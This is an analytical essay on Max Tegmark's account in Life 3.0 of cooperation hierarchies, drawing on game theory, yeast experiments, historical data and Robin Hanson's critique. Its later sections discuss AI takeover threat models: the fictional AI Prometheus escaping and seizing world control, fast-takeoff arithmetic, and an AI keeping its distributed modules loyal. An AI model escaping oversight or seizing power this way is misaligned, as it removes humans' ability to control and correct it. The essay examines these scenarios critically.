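# Max Tegmark on hierarchies of cooperation, from cells to AI singletons and cosmic civilizations

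## Tegmark's argument and the game theory behind it

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked mainly in cosmology before turning to artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2010s. He co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced technology, and he advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond the human level. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) explores what could happen to life on Earth and beyond if people build such machines. The title comes from a division of life into three stages. In Life 1.0, evolution fixes both an organism's body and its behavior. Humans are Life 2.0, which can change its behavior through learning and culture but keeps the body it inherits. Life 3.0 would redesign both its body and its behavior.

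Tegmark's book describes how cells, people, companies and nations compete and cooperate at several levels at once. At each level they tend to form power hierarchies, in which entities give up some power to a higher level that coordinates them, as citizens do to a government. Tegmark asks whether superintelligent AI would add more levels on top. The present world is multipolar, with several independent powers at the top level, while a unipolar world would have only one.

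### The argument in outline

Tegmark presents his argument in two sections of chapter 4, "Game Theory and Power Hierarchies" and "How Technology Affects Hierarchies", and extends it to space in chapter 6, under "Cosmic Hierarchies". The argument has five steps.

1. Entities cooperate where cooperation pays. Some cells merged into animals and ceded power to a brain. People cede it to a chief, a boss or a government, and groups of people to bodies such as the European Union.
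2. Cheats can ruin cooperation in a large group, so the members may all do better by empowering a higher level to punish them. The arrangement lasts only if those below also do better by going along with those above.
3. Technology enlarges the hierarchies. Better transport makes coordination over long distances more valuable, and better communication makes it easier. Tegmark traces this from the first cells that signaled to their neighbors, through nervous systems and language, to ancient empires and globalization.
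4. Superintelligent AI would improve both technologies dramatically, so the "natural expectation" is that the trend will continue, perhaps to solar systems and galaxies.
5. Physics limits control. No message travels faster than light, so a distant ruler could not manage local affairs in detail.

The first two steps are based on game theory, and the third on a reading of biology and history. The fourth extends that reading to a technology that does not exist yet. Tegmark does not use these steps to make a forecast. He ends the chapter 4 discussion by saying that nobody knows how a superintelligent future would be governed, and that some people expect more authoritarian rule while others expect more individual freedom. In chapter 6, he calls it "a wide-open question" whether cooperation across space would depend mainly on mutual benefit or on threats.

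### Bostrom and Wright before Tegmark

The idea that history points toward a single world power is older than *Life 3.0*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such an outcome a singleton, which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence or supremacy, and to effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

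Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than world government. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also counted a world in which all advanced cultures shared the same values, and one in which everybody followed a moral code that required them to favor fellow followers, so that holdouts did better by joining. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach. Tegmark's unipolar Earth and Bostrom's singleton therefore overlap but are not quite the same.

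In the same note, Bostrom traced the growth of social organization from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and then multinational organizations and regional alliances. He wrote that extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. He thought it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, a firmer opinion than any Tegmark offers on the question. Bostrom's only reference for the trend was *Nonzero* (1999), by the journalist Robert Wright.

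Wright's book takes its title from a distinction in game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a non-zero-sum game both can gain or both can lose. In the introduction to *Nonzero*, republished online as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), Wright argued that new technologies keep creating richer non-zero-sum games, and that social structures then evolve that turn this potential into mutual benefit. The Carnegie Endowment's summary (2001) of a talk Wright gave there includes a small-scale example. The Shoshone, a Native American people, hunted rabbits with large nets that took several people to work, so the technology led to a division of labor.

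Wright accepted that the powerful often exploit the weak, and claimed only that gains outweigh losses over the long run. He also told his Carnegie Endowment audience that conflict between societies has helped cooperation within them, because a common enemy draws people together. This makes it harder to extend the trend to the whole planet, since a planet-wide power would have no rival society to unite its people. Wright answered in 2001 that shared problems such as global warming, AIDS and terrorism would push states to give up parts of their sovereignty.

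Compared with Bostrom's note, Tegmark's account adds cells and animals at the beginning and transport as a cause. Wright had already included both, applying his scheme to genes, cells and animals and naming the wheel and the steamship alongside the telegraph. Tegmark's most distinctive contribution is his use of physics. Bostrom had remarked that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect one another. Tegmark asks how much control a power could exercise within its own territory when every order takes time to arrive.

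Wright has since brought AI into his own version. *The God Test* (Wright, 2026) presents AI's arrival as a threshold in the planet's history and includes a chapter titled "The Singularity and the Singleton". According to Undark's *Book Review* (2026), he foresees something like a global brain whose neurons are increasingly AIs. He draws a political lesson from this, and the episode notes for Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), a *Scaling Laws* podcast conversation about the book, describe him as calling for new forms of international governance.

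A review of *The God Test* in The New Republic dismisses the idea that evolution has a direction as "nonsense", pointing out that bacteria, algae and worms are still around and that many simple creatures evolved recently. This objection is stronger against Wright, who sees a direction and possibly a purpose in the history of life, than against Tegmark, who needs only the claim that some lineages and societies added levels when better signaling and transport made it possible. Surviving bacteria don't contradict that claim, but they do count against treating the growth of hierarchies as a law, and anyone who extrapolates to a singleton assumes something close to such a law. The reviewer also doubts that a shared danger will unify nations, since eighty years of nuclear weapons have made them "neither wiser nor more cooperative".

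### Enforcement in a two-player game

Game theory studies how the choices of rational players combine into outcomes that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, none of them may have intended. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Tegmark uses the concept to explain both why cooperation happens and why it needs policing.

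The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this explanation. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever B does, A does better by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same goes for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

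An enforcer now taxes each player 0.5 and fines anyone who defects 3. Mutual cooperation pays 2.5 each, and a lone defector gets 5 − 0.5 − 3 = 1.5. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and both players are better off than they were without the enforcer, even after tax. Since both players pay the tax whatever they do, it doesn't affect the choice between cooperating and defecting. To sustain cooperation, the fine only has to exceed 2, the amount a player gains by cheating a cooperator.

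This is the logic behind Tegmark's claim that people may benefit from letting a government enforce laws. He extends it to the body, where the immune system acts as a police force that kills cells which release viruses or turn cancerous. Cells can't choose to cooperate by calculating the benefits, as citizens can, so natural selection has to produce their cooperation. The cells of one body also share nearly all their genes, which gives them a common interest that two strangers lack.

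Repeated interaction can also sustain cooperation, without an enforcer. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied prisoner's dilemmas that the same players repeat, and Wright discussed the results in an appendix to *Nonzero*. According to a passage quoted in the weblog post *Trust and Communication* (2002), cooperation can arise without formal communication, among vampire bats as well as in very small human societies, provided the same individuals keep meeting. To see why, suppose that players facing the payoffs above each cooperate until the other defects, and defect forever after. Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while cooperating earns 3 every time. If the chance of a further round is *w*, cooperation holds as long as 3/(1 − *w*) is at least 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be at least one half. In a crowd of strangers who seldom meet twice, *w* is low, which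 fits Tegmark's description of enforcement as a need of large groups.

The repeated game also has a second equilibrium, in which everybody always defects, and Nash's concept does not determine which of the two a population will reach. Tegmark relies on this when he describes the present world as stuck in a multipolar equilibrium and adds that a unipolar one would "probably" be stable as well. He asks readers to imagine a federation of nations without armies, in which everyone shares one language, one culture, the same values and the same level of prosperity. This generous assumption removes most of the reasons anyone would have to break away, so the example shows that a world government could be stable among people who already agree, but gives little evidence about whether it would be stable among people as they are now.

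### When an equilibrium is oppressive

The same game can also harm its players. The table shows A's payoffs if the enforcer raises the tax to 2.5 and imposes a separate fine of 3 on anyone who refuses to pay.

| What A and B do | No enforcer | Tax 0.5 | Tax 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate and pay any tax | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A defects alone, but pays | 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
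| Both defect, but pay | 1 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Both cooperate, A alone refuses the tax | – | – | 0 |

Everyone who obeys now gets 0.5, less than the 1 they had with no enforcer. Yet obedience is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by rebelling alone. If A refuses the tax, A gets 0, and if A also defects, A pays two fines and gets −1. Any tax above 2 but below the fine of 3 leaves the players worse off than they were without an enforcer and still deters a lone rebel.

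Tegmark writes that if a government gives its citizens too little in return for obedience, they may change their strategy and overthrow it. But overthrowing a government takes many people acting at once, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash's theory assumes that there are no coalitions and that each participant acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. In the example, A and B would both gain from a revolt that put the enforcer out of action, since even mutual defection gives them a payoff of 1. If the revolt left the enforcer in place, they would pay the fines and be worse off than before. A hierarchy can therefore satisfy Nash's condition at every level and still be open to revolution, or be miserable for everyone at the bottom.

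A smaller problem is that Tegmark defines a Nash equilibrium too strictly. He describes it as a situation in which any party "would be worse off if they altered their strategy", but the standard definition requires only that no party would be better off. At a tax of exactly 3, a player gets 0 whether they pay or refuse, so obedience is still a Nash equilibrium under the standard definition but not under Tegmark's. Few of his conclusions depend on such ties.

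A more serious problem is that the example simply assumes the enforcer will carry out its threat to fine offenders. If punishing a rebel would also harm the enforcer, it may prefer to let the rebel go, and a rebel who foresees this will not be deterred. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out equilibria that depend on threats that are not credible, as the encyclopedia article *Nash equilibrium* explains. Tegmark does not mention this concept, but in chapter 6 he imagines a machine that punishes automatically, which would make the threat credible.

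### Kinds of hierarchy

Tegmark stresses that many different equilibria are possible, with very different ways of living together. He sorts hierarchies by whether their members can leave. Most employees can, religious cults strongly discourage it, and the citizens of North Korea can no more leave than the cells in a human body can. He also notes that some hierarchies hold together mainly because their members benefit, while others rely on threats and fear. In some hierarchies the lower levels can vote on what the higher ones do, while in others they can only persuade them or pass information upward.

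In the tax example, the freedom to leave limits the tax. If A and B can leave at any time and live without an enforcer, for a payoff of 1 each, then any tax above 2 drives them out. If they cannot leave, the tax can rise to 3. Voting matters for a related reason, because it lets people change course together, which the players in an oppressive equilibrium cannot do.

Technology can shift the balance in either direction. Tegmark's examples are surveillance, which strengthens the higher levels, and cryptography and online access to a free press and education, which strengthen individuals. Bostrom had made a similar point about singletons, contrasting surveillance and reliable lie detection with cryptography. In the example, the tax of 2.5 works only if the enforcer catches nearly everyone who refuses to pay it. If one refuser in five escapes, the average fine falls to 2.4. A lone refuser who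 keeps cooperating can then expect 0.6, more than the 0.5 from paying the tax.

Leaving is only possible, however, if there is somewhere else to go. Bostrom observed that when a single state goes bad, part of its population may emigrate, other states may overtake it or intervene, and more successful societies nearby may inspire reform. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce the danger.

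## Does better communication produce larger hierarchies?

Tegmark writes that small multicellular organisms became possible once cells could signal to their neighbors, which added a level to the hierarchy. Circulatory systems to move materials and nervous systems to carry messages then made large animals possible. Language let humans coordinate well enough to form villages, and further advances in communication, transport and other technology enabled the empires of antiquity. He describes globalization as only the latest example of a "multi-billion-year trend of hierarchical growth".

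Stewart (2000), in *Evolution's Arrow*, had described much the same growth in cooperation and measured it by distance. Three billion years ago, cooperation linked molecular processes about a millionth of a meter apart, the scale of an early cell. It now links people up to 12 million meters apart, roughly a ten-trillion-fold increase. But Stewart thought the growth had a different cause, the advantages of cooperation themselves, with nerves and language among the means of exploiting them. He acknowledged that most evolutionary thinkers reject the idea that evolution progresses.

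The trend may not need a driver. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes a simple null model. Life starts near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, and no lineage can drop below it, so even random changes raise average complexity over time.

### Two mechanisms and three possible claims

According to Tegmark, transport makes coordination more valuable because both sides can benefit from moving goods and living things over longer distances. He says communication makes coordination easier.

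Suppose two towns could gain 10 by exchanging salt for grain, but hauling the goods costs 12, so trade isn't worthwhile. A better road cuts the hauling cost to 4, which leaves a possible gain of 6, but sending messengers and settling disputes costs 8, so the towns still don't trade. If a postal service cuts that cost to 2, they come out 4 ahead. The towns needed both improvements to make trade worthwhile, but neither improvement requires them to have a common ruler.

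Better communication could permit larger hierarchies, be necessary for them, or cause them to form. Tegmark's wording ("became possible", "allowed", "enabled") mostly supports the claim that it permits them. But he also calls the trend "technology-driven" and expects superintelligent AI to extend it. That expectation requires a stronger claim, because if communication only raises the limit on how large a hierarchy can get, AI would raise the limit further without making hierarchies likely to reach it.

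### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Biologists can test the beginning of the sequence in the laboratory. Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten initially identical populations in shaken tubes of nutrient broth. Each day they let the yeast settle for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to a fresh tube. After the first week, they replaced the settling with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favored them. After 60 daily transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations.

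The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers after dividing. When the team separated some clusters into single cells and watched them for 16 hours, each cell grew into a new cluster, and separate cells never joined together. Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, attribute the snowflake form to a single mutation, the loss of ACE2, a protein that controls other genes. So clusters could form without a new signal evolving first. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that, within about 70 generations, clusters also appeared in all ten populations of a dairy yeast that diverged from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago.

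The clusters then began to adapt as units. Under stronger selection for fast settling, they grew larger before reproducing. They also evolved a simple division of labor, in which a few cells died and created weak points where small offspring clusters could break off. The dying cells never exceeded 2% of the total, and they used a self-destruction mechanism that the ancestral single-celled yeast already had.

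Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues began a much longer experiment in 2018, which they described in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023). They deleted the ACE2 gene from yeast, then selected 15 populations for size over 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and its radius from 16 to 434 micrometers. The largest clusters were over a millimeter across, comparable to a fruit fly.

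Bozdag and colleagues attribute this growth to mechanical changes. The cells became longer and thinner, and their branches wrapped around one another, so a cluster held together even when some of its bonds broke. The material went from weaker than gelatin to as tough as wood. Cells at the center of a cluster had the same size and shape as cells at its edge so, unlike cells in an animal embryo, they showed no sign of adjusting their shape to their position. A follow-up, *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, links the change in cell shape to lower levels of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape.

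Yeast have added another level of hierarchy this way. Herron (2019) describes an experiment by Jordan Gulli and colleagues in which solitary snowflake clusters survived poorly. The yeast evolved groups of thousands of clusters, stuck together with protein and DNA.

These experiments count against the claim that new signaling is necessary for small multicellular groups, but they don't show how animals began. Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021) stress in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* that settling selection selects directly for size and does not copy any particular natural environment. A millimeter-wide lump of similar cells is also much simpler than a body with organs.

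Tegmark's account works better for larger bodies, and transport is the first example. The ten yeast populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic, because oxygen had to diffuse in from outside and more cells went without it in a bigger cluster. Bozdag and colleagues note that large size gives organisms an evolutionary incentive to solve this problem. Growth would then be part of the reason circulation evolved, and further growth would partly depend on it.

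Nervous systems also arose in animals that already had many cells, and they evolved before blood vessels. Jellyfish have nerves but no blood vessels, and sponges have neither. Jablonka (2005), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, argues that nervous systems changed how information passes between cells and profoundly altered the animals that had them. They also let animals pass on learned behavior, which was a new kind of heredity. This fits Tegmark's nervous-system step and helps explain how communication within bodies could lead to culture shared between animals. Trees, however, have transport vessels but no nerves, and they grow larger than any animal.

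### Why related cells cooperate

A dying yeast cell leaves no descendants, so biologists need to explain its behavior. They usually use Hamilton's rule, which predicts that natural selection favors a sacrifice when *rB* − *C* > 0. *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. Suppose a cell gives up one offspring so that its neighbor can have two more. If the two cells are genetically identical, *r* is 1 and *rB* − *C* is 2 − 1 = 1, so selection favors the sacrifice. If they are full siblings, *r* is one half and the sacrifice breaks even. If they are unrelated, *r* is 0 and *rB* − *C* is −1, so selection works against it.

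Snowflake yeast get this relatedness without policing. The shape of a cluster ensures that each offspring cluster descends from a single cell, so its cells are nearly always genetically identical. Citizens and business partners have no such genetic interest in common, so they need another reason to cooperate, such as mutual benefit, repeated dealings or the enforcement that Tegmark emphasizes.

The same contrast runs through research on major evolutionary transitions, in which formerly independent units come to live and reproduce as parts of a larger one. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), defining the transitions broadly as changes in how life stores and transmits heritable information. This definition does not directly support Tegmark's argument, because heritable information passes mainly from parents to offspring, whereas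 his argument depends on messages that coordinate the members of a group.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) use a narrower definition. The units must no longer be able to reproduce on their own, and there must be so little conflict between them that the whole behaves like a single organism. A cooperative group forms first, then becomes an organism as its members specialize, come to depend on one another and communicate to coordinate the group.

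West and colleagues think communication can matter at every stage, but they don't treat it as sufficient by itself. A member of a group can ignore signals or send false ones. Signals stay reliable if faking them is impossible or harms the sender, or if sender and receiver have a common interest, as they do when they are closely related. In experiments with bacteria that coordinate by releasing small molecules, selection favored the signaling when relatedness was high and worked against it when relatedness was low. Better signaling may therefore be as much a result of cooperation as a cause of it.

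Slime molds show that signaling alone achieves little. Their cells live independently, but when food runs out they attract one another with chemical signals and gather into a body that spreads spores. West and colleagues do not count this as a major transition, because the cells can live alone for many generations and enough conflict remains for cheats to evolve. Multicellularity that organisms cannot abandon has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after dividing.

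A recent yeast experiment also suggests that large size is poor evidence that a group has become a unit. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with floc yeast, whose separate cells stick together. Floc yeast reached visible size much more easily, but nearly all of their evolutionary gains came from faster growth, with little improvement in how well the groups survived. Snowflake yeast gained mainly as groups.

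These findings also weaken Tegmark's comparison of the immune system to a police force. West and colleagues conclude that suppressing competition played a limited role when members of one species merged into a larger organism, because there was little competition to suppress. The main exception is social insects such as honeybees, whose workers destroy each other's eggs. An immune system can still help keep a body together even if its cells first joined for other reasons.

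### Where human societies fit

West and colleagues list humans among the species that have not made a major transition, because people can reproduce outside any particular group and still have many conflicts within it. Szathmáry includes societies with language in his list of major transitions, and describes them as large-scale cooperation among non-relatives who negotiate a division of labor. The two papers partly address different questions, since West and colleagues leave language out to concentrate on new kinds of organism.

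Tegmark's emphasis on communication has its best biological support in human cooperation, because unrelated people who want to divide up work have to agree on who does what. But cooperation probably also shaped communication. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) proposes a feedback loop in which pressure to cooperate drove changes in communication, brains and technology, which made further cooperation possible.

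*Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* argues that human specialization has more in common with partnerships between unrelated organisms than with the cells of a body. Such partnerships often rely on enforcement. Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid expel bacteria that fail to glow. Governments that punish cheats are more like these partnerships than like a brain. According to West and colleagues, sanctions like those of legumes and squid can maintain cooperation even when relatedness is low, but may not suppress conflict enough to produce a new organism.

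### Size and information in past societies

Humans probably had language for tens of thousands of years before they built permanent villages, so language alone can't explain when villages appeared. Empires needed some way to send orders and keep accounts, but they didn't all need the same inventions. The Inca ruled millions of people without horses or conventional writing, relying on roads, relay runners and records kept on knotted cords.

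The Seshat database allows a broader test. It records population, territory, levels of administration, writing, money and other features of past societies. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications*, Jaeweon Shin and colleagues used it to study hundreds of societies on several continents over thousands of years. They combined the measures into a few scales and looked at whether growth in size came before or after growth in information processing, which includes writing and record-keeping.

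Societies first grew in population and territory until they reached what the team called a scale threshold. After that, most of the change was in information processing and economic systems. Once a society passed a second point, the information threshold, it could grow much larger again. This later growth fits Tegmark's view well, because better information processing seems to have removed a limit on size. But the earlier growth came before the main improvements in information processing, and the problems of running a larger society may have prompted those improvements. The order of events doesn't prove causation in either case.

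In a 2022 paper in *Science Advances*, Peter Turchin and colleagues used Seshat to test 17 possible drivers of social complexity, representing rival theories that stress public goods, class conflict, warfare or agriculture. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of these drivers and checked how well each helped to predict later changes in complexity. The best-supported combination was rising agricultural productivity and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

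This finding fits poorly with a history in which states grow because coordination benefits everyone. Horses are a transport technology, so the finding supports a link between transport and the size of states. But cavalry also let rulers attack and punish over longer distances, and a state may have grown because its neighbors feared it or needed its protection from others. Tegmark accepts that threats hold some hierarchies together, but when he explains the trend, he mentions only the mutual benefits of transport.

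Both studies depend on patchy records, and large literate states left far more evidence than small societies without writing. In 2021, researchers retracted their prominent Seshat paper on belief in moralizing gods after critics showed that the analysis had treated missing data as evidence that the belief was absent. The military finding concerns different variables, but it also depends on accurate coding of societies that left few traces.

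### More states, with more organizations above them

The number of independent states has risen since 1945, while communication and transport have improved enormously. The United Nations had 51 founding members and has had 193 members since 2011. Some of the increase comes from existing countries that joined late, but much of it comes from the breakup of colonial empires and, later, of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

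The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explained in *The Size of Nations* (2003) how open trade can favor small states. A larger country spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but it also has to impose common policies on people who want different things. In a simplified version of their argument, each citizen of a country of size *s* bears a burden of 1/*s* from taxes and *s* from unwanted policies, so the total burden is lowest when *s* = 1.

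Now suppose that trade stops at the border, so a larger country also gives each citizen a larger market, worth 0.75*s*. The net cost becomes 1/*s* + 0.25*s*, which is lowest when *s* = 2. Free trade gives citizens of small countries access to the large market too, so the best size falls back to 1. Cheaper transport can therefore expand economic cooperation while leading people to prefer smaller countries.

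Tegmark could reply that his trend concerns the number of levels and the distances they cover, and that new levels have grown above the smaller states. The European Union's predecessor began with six members in 1958, and the union now has 27. Small countries can prosper through trade partly because bodies such as the World Trade Organization maintain common rules. This is a fair reply, but a trend toward more levels need not put more power at the top. The newer levels are mostly weaker than the states below them. The European Union, for example, has no army of its own and lets members leave, as Britain did in 2020.

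Tegmark's own qualifications allow for this outcome. He writes that larger structures have usually let their parts keep much autonomy, though he notes the view that hierarchy has sometimes made those parts less diverse and easier to replace. He adds that coordinating over long distances is wasteful when there is no need for it. He also contrasts surveillance with cryptography and a free press. The same network can carry a government's orders, its citizens' private messages and its critics' articles, so faster communication alone doesn't determine who gains power.

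## Would the trend lead to a single AI in control of Earth?

Chapter 4 of *Life 3.0* describes two ways in which one power could come to control Earth. In the gradual route, communication and transport keep improving and hierarchies keep growing until a single top level covers the planet. In the sudden route, one company, government or machine gets so far ahead in AI that nobody can stop it. The history of cells, animals and empires is evidence only about the gradual route, because the sudden one depends mainly on how quickly AI can improve.

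### A sudden lead

Tegmark opens the book with a story about a sudden route to control of Earth. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that specializes in programming AI systems. On a Friday morning it is slightly worse at this than its makers, but by 2 p.m. its fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks. The team uses it to earn money, then to influence news and public opinion, and finally to take over the world. In other versions of the story, Prometheus escapes and takes over by itself.

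Tegmark defines a fast takeoff as a rise from subhuman to vastly superhuman AI within days, not decades. Like Bostrom, he thinks it would make a unipolar outcome easier, because rivals would have no time to copy the technology. Suppose two companies' systems improve at the same rate, but one company started 30 days earlier. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 6% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion.

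Whether capability could double that fast depends on engineering and cost. New software might take minutes or hours to write, but new hardware might take months or years to build, so Tegmark gives the Omegas far more computing power than their first program can use well. He also points out that an AI that costs $1 million per hour of human-level work would not start improving itself, because human programmers would be cheaper. The explosion starts only when the AI's cost falls far below their wages.

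A power that won this way might also need less consent than earlier rulers did. Tegmark notes that human police may refuse to carry out an atrocity, but an automated force would not. He thinks a totalitarian state with such a force would be virtually impossible to overthrow.

### A stable equilibrium that nobody reaches

Even if Tegmark is right that a unipolar world would be stable with present technology, the gradual route might never lead to one, because the present multipolar world is stable too.

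Suppose two blocs each decide whether to keep an army. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both disarm under a common government and 2 if both stay armed. If only one disarms, it gets 0 and the armed bloc gets 3. Joint disarmament is a Nash equilibrium, because a bloc that rearmed alone would drop from 4 to 3. Staying armed is also an equilibrium, even though both blocs prefer joint disarmament, because a bloc that disarmed alone would drop from 2 to 0.

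Disarming is the better choice for a bloc only if *p*, the chance that the other bloc will disarm, is above two thirds. Disarming is worth 4*p* on average, while staying armed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Better communication might raise *p* by making inspections easier, but the stability of the disarmed world does not raise it. Tegmark concedes that the present population "might be unable or unwilling to switch". A fast takeoff avoids the problem of trust, since a bloc with a large enough lead could disarm the other by force.

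### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed *Life 3.0* in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that a slow historical trend toward coordination "hardly implies that one AI will quickly arise and take over the world". His logic is correct, because a trend that took billions of years gives no reason to expect a takeover within days.

It is less clear that Tegmark made this inference. He discusses the trend in a part of chapter 4 called "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios", which considers alternatives to the Prometheus story. He says there that experts disagree about both fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome, and that "we simply don't know yet". Hanson quotes him on the trend but stops just before Tegmark explains why some control would remain local. In the chapter's closing summary, Tegmark says that an intelligence explosion lasting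 years or decades may be more likely to leave many fairly independent powers.

Hanson did find some grounds for a stronger reading in chapter 5, though. In a scenario where many superintelligent AIs respect one another's property, Tegmark asks why the balance of power should last for millennia, "rather than the AIs merging or the smartest one taking over". In a scenario where competing humans control several such AIs, he writes that the situation "might prove rather unstable and short-lived", because whoever seems to be ahead could be tempted to strike first. He adds that the losing side might cut corners and let its AI escape. Hanson took these passages to mean that a world of several AIs naturally turns into a world of one. Tegmark's wording is more tentative, but he gives little argument for the instability and then sets aside the case of several human-controlled AIs.

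Hanson also doubted that there would be a fast takeoff. He saw little reason to expect one small team to find a simple, general design for intelligence and keep it secret, since teams in the past usually had only modest leads. Since 2017, language models have acquired a wide range of skills from one general training method, which fits Tegmark's suspicion that simple, general designs exist. But the models needed enormous amounts of data and hardware, and several competing companies built them, which fits Hanson's view.

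Tegmark ends chapter 4 by calling "what will happen" a trick question, because the people who build AI can influence the outcome. He has since taken a firmer position on what they should do. In October 2025 his Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Such a ban would block the sudden route no matter who was in the lead.

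### Four months or ten seconds

Even an AI that controlled Earth would be limited by the time its signals take to cross the planet. Tegmark puts the round trip at about 0.1 second. This is reasonable, since light would take 0.13 second to go halfway around the surface and back, or 0.085 second if it could pass straight through. He concludes that a brain the size of Earth could have truly global thoughts only about as fast as a human brain does.

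A small machine that takes a billionth of a second per operation can perform 100 million operations during a 0.1-second wait. Tegmark writes that the wait would feel like "four months" to a person. He doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed by counting each operation as one thought and assuming that a human thought takes 0.1 second. A person would then need ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to have 100 million thoughts.

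The weak point is the assumption that one operation equals one thought, since a single operation may do no more than add two numbers. If a thought takes a million operations, one after another, the machine has only 100 thoughts while it waits, and the delay feels like ten seconds. At 100 million operations per thought, the delay feels like 0.1 second, as it does to a person. Operations that run side by side add no time, so the length of the delay as the machine experiences it depends on how many operations must happen in sequence, which can't be determined from Tegmark's figure for the machine's speed.

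Even a wait of four months would not rule out central control. Tegmark compares it to asking permission for trivial decisions through letters carried by Columbus-era ships, but Spain governed much of the Americas for about three centuries by letters that crossed the Atlantic under sail. The delay prevented detailed management, so Spanish officials there made many decisions themselves, and they could set aside royal orders that didn't suit local conditions with the formula "I obey but do not carry out".

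A ruling AI could also do its thinking in one building instead of spreading it across the planet. In a building 100 meters long, a signal can travel from end to end and back in less than a millionth of a second. The AI could send orders from there to factories, power stations and armies, which act so slowly that a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters.

### Which decisions suit a central power

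Delegating decisions can make sense for reasons other than delay. In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) suggest that organizations should decide jointly about things that depend on one another and separately about things that don't. Central control suits large, uniform tasks such as making and delivering vaccines, because nearly everyone needs the same thing. Caring for individual patients suits local control because it requires many different responses.

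The number of ways to match responses to situations grows quickly with the number of situations. If a ruler has to match ten responses to ten situations, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and only some will work. If the problem splits into two independent halves, with five situations and five responses in each, two local managers each face only 120 possible pairings, which makes both jobs far easier. But this works only if the halves are independent. For example, two managers who each controlled half of the same river might make things worse.

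Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that a hierarchy fails when its largest decisions are too complex for any person or committee at the top. Their example is the command economy, whose planners could not understand all the resources and labor they had to allocate. A superintelligent planner could handle more complexity, so the failure of Soviet planning doesn't show that an AI would fail too. But the AI's task might also be harder than the Soviet planners' was, especially if its subjects included other AIs. Its mistakes would still affect more of the system than local mistakes do and take longer to undo.

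### Keeping the modules loyal

An AI that delegates has to trust its delegates, a danger Tegmark calls "mind fragmentation". Before Prometheus breaks out, it figures out how to give its many modules, on computers around the world, goals and incentives that will make them act as one. It has to keep control of its parts, as the Omegas had to keep control of it. Tegmark leaves open how large a system an AI could hold together, even after a fast takeoff.

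*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described one possible solution before Tegmark's book was published. It considered emulations, computer programs that would mimic particular human brains closely enough to do those people's work. An organization could test one emulation thoroughly, save it, and make as many copies as it needed, all starting with the same values. Because experience might change those values, the organization would delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one.

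Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that accept sacrifices such as deletion for shared aims. He thought competition would favor these groups. They could save a rested, focused worker and use a new copy of it for every short task, while emulations that refused deletion would get tired and lose business. A superorganism could also staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force with copies that agreed with one another, and even assign a separate copy to watch each of the other residents.

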